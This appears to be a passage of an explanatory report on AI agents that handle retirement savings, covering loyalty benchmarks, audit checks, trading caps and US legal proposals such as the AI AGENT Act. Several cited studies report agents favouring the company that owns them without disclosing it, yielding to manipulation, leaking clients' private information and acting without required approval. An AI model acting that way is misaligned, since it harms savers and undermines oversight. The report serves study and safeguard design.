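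Nay then gave models the circumstances and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. A model that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small OpenAI model from 2020 scored 27%, the version before GPT-3.5 scored 73%, and GPT-3.5 scored 78%. The 27% may be so low partly because models could answer "unsure", while Nay counted only cases with a definite answer.

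A more serious weakness is that GPT-3.5 both wrote the answer key and took the test, and Nay's planned check by paralegals was not complete. In the M&T example, several steps labeled in the key as the court's negative view only restate the workers' allegations. The test is now mainly of historical interest. Nay hoped that telling an agent to serve as a fiduciary would convey expectations that no list of rules could cover, but when Bakshi and colleagues tried such an instruction, it did not make portfolio advice more stable.

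Newer tests measure what models do. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, information about pairs of companies, one whose share price later rose and one whose price fell. It also told each model which of the two companies owned it. When the owner changed from the rising company to the falling one, most models tended to favour the falling one. No model mentioned the ownership in more than about 14% of its answers or reasoning. Telling the models to be transparent made the shift larger. An honest adviser could not have known which share would rise, so the shift is better evidence of disloyalty than the number of wrong picks.

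Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether agents resist outsiders. In their financial advice scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about the client's need for ready cash. The researchers also measured how much private information an agent gives away. They weight each private fact from 1 to 3 by importance, and score from 0 to 1 how fully the other side can infer it:

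leakage = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose an agent asks an IRA provider to lower a saver's fee. The saver wants to hide the highest fee she would accept (weight 3), her lack of other offers (weight 2) and her deadline (weight 1). If the provider can fully infer the highest fee (1), gets a hint that she has no other offers (0.33) and learns nothing about the deadline (0), leakage is (3 + 0.66 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.61.

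Huang and colleagues then trained small models to leak less and to ignore manipulation. Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges, and the share of correct decisions rose by up to 29 points, so training can improve loyal conduct. But their reward was the task score minus half the leakage, which means an agent that finished the task and revealed everything would score higher (0.5) than one that made a little progress and revealed nothing (0.33). A firm with a strict duty of confidentiality would need a much larger penalty for leakage, or code that blocks the disclosure.

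*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) converted five duties from agency law, including loyalty and confidentiality, into automatic checks on the logs of negotiating agents. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. Agents that followed fixed rules succeeded without a breach in 92% of cases. The negotiations were mostly consumer deals, not investments, but the method would suit a brokerage account, where every order is already logged.

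### Four checks for an audit

An auditor can test a retirement agent the same way, by changing one thing at a time and comparing the advice. The test should cover the whole agent, including its menu, instructions and surrounding code. The firm should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, and repeat some cases unchanged to measure random variation.

To check loyalty, the auditor offers two equivalent funds with invented names and changes only which one pays the firm more. Suppose 1,000 test clients go through both versions. On average, the agent puts 0.4 percentage points more into a fund when that fund pays the firm, and the differences between clients have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin of error is:

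1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,000 = 1.2 points

The true average shift could therefore be as large as 1.6 points. At a firm managing $10 billion, that would be $160 million. If the favoured fund paid the firm 0.75% more a year, the firm would gain $1.2 million annually from a bias that might pass the test.

A pass would show that this incentive, presented in this way, has little effect on average. The incentive could still have a large effect on a small group, such as people about to roll over their savings, so the auditor should examine such groups separately. Comparisons of this kind also cannot detect a bias built into the menu.

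The second check changes one fact about the client. Moving the retirement date from 25 years away to two should normally lower the recommended share of stocks, but changing the client's sex should not affect the advice. When Hu and colleagues changed the age, race or sex of customers in a credit-scoring test, models that reason at length before answering were generally less stable than the others.

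An auditor can test an agent by changing one fact in a client's profile and checking whether the agent's advice changes in the right direction. A pass would not show that the advice changes by the right amount or that the agent handles combinations of facts well. For example, a client who retires in two years with a large pension may be able to hold more stocks than one without. With ten facts and three possible values for each, an auditor needs only 20 changes to test the facts one at a time from a single starting profile, but there are 59,049 possible profiles.

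For the third check, the auditor repeats a client's answer about risk, first unchanged, then reworded, then one level higher or lower. The advice should barely change in the first two cases. In the third, the agent should ask the client about the change before trading. A pass would show that the agent is consistent, but not that its advice is suitable. A program that put every client in 60% stocks would pass most of this check, but it would fail the second check because its advice would ignore the retirement date.

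The last check is to replay old cases after each model update, with real trading switched off. The firm needs a log of the client's messages, account data and market prices exactly as the agent received them. If the new version asks a question that the old one did not, the log won't contain the client's answer, so the auditor has to stop the replay or use a simulated client from that point.

A pass would show that the update did not change the agent's decisions in those cases, but the old decisions could still have been wrong. If the logs contain no market crash, the test also would not show how the new version would act in one. A changed decision is not necessarily a failure, because the new version may have corrected a mistake. Under Lange's account, the firm should also tell clients about material changes.

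### Caps and approvals

No audit will find every error, so a firm also needs to limit the damage an undetected error can do. A daily trading cap is simple but can protect less than it appears to. An agent allowed to trade 5% of a $200,000 account each day can trade $10,000 a day and the equivalent of the whole account in 20 trading days. The firm should therefore add a monthly cap, and both caps should apply to the total traded so that the agent cannot avoid them by splitting orders.

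Caps can also delay useful trades. Suppose the account holds its target mix of 60% stocks ($120,000) and 40% bonds ($80,000), and stocks fall by 30%, to $84,000. Returning to the target mix requires buying $14,400 of stocks, which would take two days under a $10,000 daily cap. That delay is usually worth accepting to limit a runaway agent.

Withdrawals are harder to reverse than trades, so a firm could set the agent's withdrawal allowance at zero and require approval for each one. It could also require approval for rollovers, annuity purchases and changes to who inherits the account. The approval screen should show the amount, the destination, the likely tax and whether the saver can reverse the action. In Liu's tests, models made an agreement or shared a protected document without a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, which supports enforcing approval in code.

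Requiring a person to approve an agent's proposals protects savers only if that person considers them. ZwillGen describes an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts run by AI. If each account produces one proposal a week, an adviser working 40 hours has 14.4 seconds to review each one. If code approves routine rebalancing and sends the adviser only the most unusual 1% of proposals, the adviser has 24 minutes for each.

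Savers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a saver catches 80% of serious errors when the agent asks for approval four times a year, but only 10% when it asks 200 times. Adding approvals for small trades would then raise the chance of missing a mistaken rollover from 20% to 90%. These figures are invented, and a firm would need to measure its own. It could measure them by occasionally inserting a false proposal, such as a withdrawal the saver never requested, with code to stop the payment. Airport security similarly tests whether staff notice images of weapons added to X-ray screens.

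A firm may still prefer to ask for approval too often, because each approval helps it argue that the saver directed the trade. For withdrawals, a delay can protect a saver who approves without reading. The firm could notify her at once and hold the money for 24 hours. This would be a nuisance in an emergency, but it would give her time to notice a mistake and cancel.

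## Proposals to change the law and the case for keeping it

A careful firm could adopt all of those tests and limits under current law. But some firms won't, and some companies whose agents handle savings may owe no duty. Regulators, legal scholars and one senator disagree about how much of this calls for new law.

### The case for the law as it stands

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins considers the agency's mandate technology-neutral. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". On this view, an adviser that puts 90% of a 63-year-old's only savings into stocks must justify that decision to the same standard whether a person, a formula or a language model picked the portfolio. The firm owes the duty whatever tool it uses, so its use of AI does not require a new statute.

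Rules about particular technologies also become outdated. Brian Daly (2025), head of the SEC's investment management division, recalled in *Remarks To The American Bar Association* that regulators once required firms to store records on write-once media such as CD-ROMs, but the industry then moved on to better systems. Retirement law has such a rule in exemption 2020-02, which excludes robo-advice and so makes the existing law less neutral than Atkins's principle.

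Atkins and two other commissioners also defended existing rules when an advisory group recommended new AI disclosures in December 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* (2026). That debate was about what public companies tell their shareholders, so it is only indirect evidence of what the commissioners think advisers owe clients.

The SEC restated advisers' duties late in 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. The guidance still relies on disclosure and consent to deal with conflicts. It also recommends that advisers review how any proxy advisory firm they hire handles its own conflicts. The guidance applies only to proxy voting, but a similar review would be sensible for an adviser that licenses an agent from a developer.

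Daly's own speech shows the main difficulty with relying on existing law. He imagined an adviser's AI agent that answers investors' questions about a fund so that they do not have to read hundreds of pages of documents. He asked, but did not answer, whether the agent's output would be marketing material or investment advice, when the agent itself would need to register, and whether the adviser, the developer or a third-party platform would be liable for bad advice.

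The questions about advice and registration are easier to answer when a registered adviser runs its own agent. Liability is harder to settle because it can involve companies that are not advisers.

In January 2026 Daly added that advisers could use AI to help with proxy votes, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with strict neutrality because it singles out software that can act on its own recommendations.

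In February he said that fears of liability were slowing the adoption of AI but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He pointed out that the industry had already adopted quantitative models, using standard disclosures and accepted compliance practices. FindKnowDo's *SEC Division Director Proposes AI-Powered Disclosure, Invites Industry Collaboration* adds that he attributed some of the fear to past SEC enforcement. The penalties against AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma both involved faults that the firms' staff knew about, so careful firms should have less reason to worry about that history.

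Daly also acknowledged that the SEC had not clarified which electronic communications its record-keeping rule covers, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). Until the SEC does, an adviser can't be sure which of its agent's conversations it has to keep.

He invited firms to propose pilot programmes or ask for no-action letters, in which SEC staff state that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. A letter can come much faster than a rule. But it relies on the firm's account of the facts, and the savers who will use the agent have no part in the request.

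The SEC is still gathering information. It scheduled a public roundtable for 9 November on machine-readable data and AI, which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence", according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). SEC examiners are reportedly asking advisers how they train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). Examiners generally cannot examine a developer that is neither an adviser nor a broker, and House Democrats asked in their June letter when such a developer must register.

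Neutrality also preserves the gaps in the old rules. Since the courts vacated DOL's 2024 rule, a stranger who recommends a single rollover usually owes no ERISA duty, whether a person or a company using an AI agent. But an agent could make the same recommendation to a million savers, far more than one person could reach.

### Removing conflicts instead of disclosing them

In July 2023 the SEC, then chaired by Gary Gensler, voted 3–2 to propose stricter rules on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". The proposal covered advisers and brokers that used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to test whether the technology factored in the firm's own interests, both before using it and after any material change, and then periodically. If the technology put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or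 neutralise its effect, even if it had disclosed the conflict and investors had consented.

Suppose an agent can choose between two equivalent index funds, one of which pays the firm 0.75% a year more. Under the proposal, the firm could have removed that fund from the menu, arranged to earn the same from both, or kept both and let ordinary code pick the cheaper one. The requirement to test again after a material change would have suited language models, which developers update often.

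Industry groups objected that the proposal was too broad. Critics thought its definition of technology could cover a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator. A firm would have had to examine every use of technology that factored in the firm's own interests, even where the client's interests came first. Critics also argued that the proposal duplicated Regulation Best Interest and abandoned the Advisers Act's reliance on disclosure. The SEC withdrew it on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other unfinished proposals, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act.

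The complaint that the 2023 proposal was too broad was fair, since a calculator that projects savings at 5% a year can hardly steer anyone. The case for relying on disclosure looks weaker now than it did in 2023. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label barely reduced the effect of a chatbot that promoted particular books. A narrower rule could apply only to software that chooses or recommends among products that pay the firm different amounts. Like the 2023 proposal, it would probably not cover software that favors products for the benefit of its developer rather than the firm.

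### Fiduciary duties for developers and deployers

The 2023 proposal would have bound only firms that the SEC already regulates. In a policy brief for Stanford University, Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to go further and make the developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries. They doubt that courts will do this on their own, because an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly.

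Their proposal would place four obligations on the company behind the agent. In a rollover, the company would have to disclose any referral fee from the IRA provider. The company could not steer savers to its own IRA in ways that materially undermined their interests. It could not use a saver's balance for advertising or to train models without informed consent. It would also need the saver's affirmative consent before the agent took a high-stakes action, such as making the transfer.

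The duty would apply only while an agent acts within the authority that the user has delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from ERISA, which makes a person a fiduciary only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. If a company's chatbot explains index funds and its agent later rebalances an account, the company would be a fiduciary only for the rebalancing.

That limit keeps the proposal modest, but it leaves out general chatbots that suggest a trade for the saver to place. ERISA's definition of a fiduciary covers paid advice as well as control. The proposal is also milder than ERISA on loyalty. It mainly targets undisclosed conflicts and steering that does material harm, whereas section 406 bans many conflicted transactions outright.

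Developers could reasonably object that a company selling access to a model may not know which of its thousands of customers manage retirement money. The brief limits the duty to agents under a company's control but does not explain how a developer and a deployer should divide that duty. Lange's suggestion to base each company's duties on what it controls would help. The developer would be responsible for a bias it trained into the model, and the deployer for the fund menu.

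European Union law imposes some of the same duties without relying on fiduciary status. Under MiFID II, its main law on investment services, any investment firm that gives advice or manages portfolios must assess whether its recommendations are suitable. It has to ask about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance. A personal recommendation about one transaction is enough to trigger this duty, whereas ERISA's five-part test requires advice to be given regularly. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the assessment. A developer could still dispute whether it is an investment firm, and workplace pensions mostly fall under separate rules.

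### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has put similar duties into a bill. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would give people the right to connect an outside agent to any large online platform. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. A July summary (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists online personal finance among the uses.

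Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July and is its only listed sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the bill as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee and likely to change there.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which announced the bill, described it as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The June draft does not use that phrase. It forbids an agent to manage an account in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes "any reasonably foreseeable harm", or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. No contract or consent can waive these duties.

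The ban on foreseeable harm is hard to apply to investing. A stock fund will very likely fall sharply at times over 25 years, so a literal reading might stop an agent from buying one. If a 30-year-old told the agent to put all her savings into one company's shares, it would have to either risk foreseeable harm or go against her directions. The FTC would have to resolve this in its regulations.

The loyalty clause also has a gap. The draft defines the agent as software and treats the company behind it separately, but the clause bans only benefits to the agent, which can't earn a fee because it is software. A court would probably read the ban to include the company, since the clause would otherwise be almost pointless, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

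The draft's duty of care requires the skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position, while ERISA requires those of someone familiar with the field. An agent that invested like a sensible amateur might meet the draft's standard but not ERISA's, although the reference to a similar position gives a saver some basis for arguing that the draft requires more.

The draft covers only platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Robinhood's September figures (150,000 agent accounts, or about 0.5% of its customers) imply a total of:

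150,000 ÷ 0.005 = 30 million

The draft's duties would therefore not cover an agent that a customer connected only to Robinhood. But someone who ran an agent on a laptop to manage an account with a larger platform would count as a provider and have to register.

A provider could gain a presumption of compliance by obtaining a certificate from an independent body. That body could earn up to half of its revenue from any one provider. The limits for experts are far lower in ERISA's computer-model exemption (10%) and the SunAmerica opinion (5%).

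Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that some of the technical foundations don't exist yet. Under the draft, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that nothing would require providers to adopt these standards, and suggest making adoption a condition of registration.

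The draft bill would do little for a saver who had already lost money. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. It lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue. It also creates a working group on agents' mistakes and misuse, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government. The bill mentions the SEC only to give its chairman a seat in this group.

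The draft does not mention the Advisers Act or ERISA, so an adviser's agent could fall under two sets of duties. The table compares how each approach treats a company that earns more when its agent picks a particular fund.

| Approach | Companies covered | Can the company keep the conflict of interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act | Investment advisers | Yes, with full disclosure and informed consent, if the advice is still in the client's best interest |
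| ERISA section 406 | Plan fiduciaries | No, unless an exemption applies |
| Withdrawn 2023 proposal | Advisers and brokers | Only if it does not put the firm's interests ahead of investors' |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers of agents with delegated authority | Yes, if they disclose it and it does not materially undermine the user's interests |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Providers of agents on large platforms | Only if it does not harm the user, who cannot waive the duty |

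An adviser could satisfy the SEC by disclosing its conflict of interest and still break the FTC's rules. Congress could avoid this by leaving registered advisers and brokers to the SEC and applying the new duties to everyone else. That would also focus the bill on the operators of customer-connected agents, whose status is now the least certain.

### Would small savers lose access to advice?

Small firms would find new duties hardest to afford. If testing and audits cost $2 million a year, a firm with 2 million accounts would pay $1 per account, while a start-up with 20,000 accounts would pay $100. On a $5,000 balance, $100 is 2%, about twice the percentage fee a typical human adviser charges.

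Some evidence suggests that firms withdraw services when duties increase. In 2017 Deloitte studied how 21 financial firms had responded to DOL's 2016 fiduciary rule. Just over half had limited or ended brokerage advice for retirement accounts, affecting about 10 million accounts. SIFMA, a trade group that opposed the rule, commissioned the study, which did not measure whether savers ended up worse off.

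Losing a decent AI agent would hurt people with little money, since financially stressed people in Gallup's survey turned to AI more often than to professional advisers.

The benefit of the duties also depends on the size of the account. If an agent steers a saver with $5,000 into a fund that costs an extra 0.75%, the saver loses $37.50 in the first year, much less than the start-up's $100. On a $200,000 rollover, the same steering costs $1,500. It would make sense to require the most expensive checks for rollovers and large accounts, and fewer checks for an agent that charges a flat fee and can buy only three outside index funds.

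### Duties to shareholders

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected on different grounds to a proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can hardly be loyal to its users.

Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders, and that the duties to patients or clients sometimes prevail. This is convincing as a matter of law, since directors may not break the law to raise profits and many advisers with fiduciary duties belong to listed companies. But Schwab's cash allocations show that the commercial pressure remains. That pressure depends mostly on how the company earns its money.

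Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. This shift would remove a large conflict of interest but could make the access problem worse. A free agent that began charging $20 a month would cost a saver with $5,000 almost 5% of the balance every year.

### Breaches that no client can see

Savers rarely learn that an agent has steered them to a costlier fund, and few lawyers would take a case to recover $37.50. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if Congress created a right to sue. They propose digital credentials that show who operates an agent and the limits of the agent's authority. They also want companies to report to the FTC when an agent acts without authorisation, causes financial damage or departs seriously from its instructions.

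Incident reports would reveal a misread retirement date more easily than a disloyal choice of fund, because the disloyal agent had permission to trade, bought what it said it would buy and triggered no alarm. The draft AI AGENT Act would let users see real-time records of an agent's actions, but a list of purchases does not include the funds the agent passed over.

Paired tests, with and without the firm's incentive, would be more likely to reveal steering, but somebody has to require or run them. An SEC examiner could already ask a registered adviser for the results of such tests. The draft would require the FTC to regularly assess agents' compliance, so the FTC could run them on companies that the SEC doesn't supervise. The FTC would need staff who understand investments, and the draft provides no money for them.
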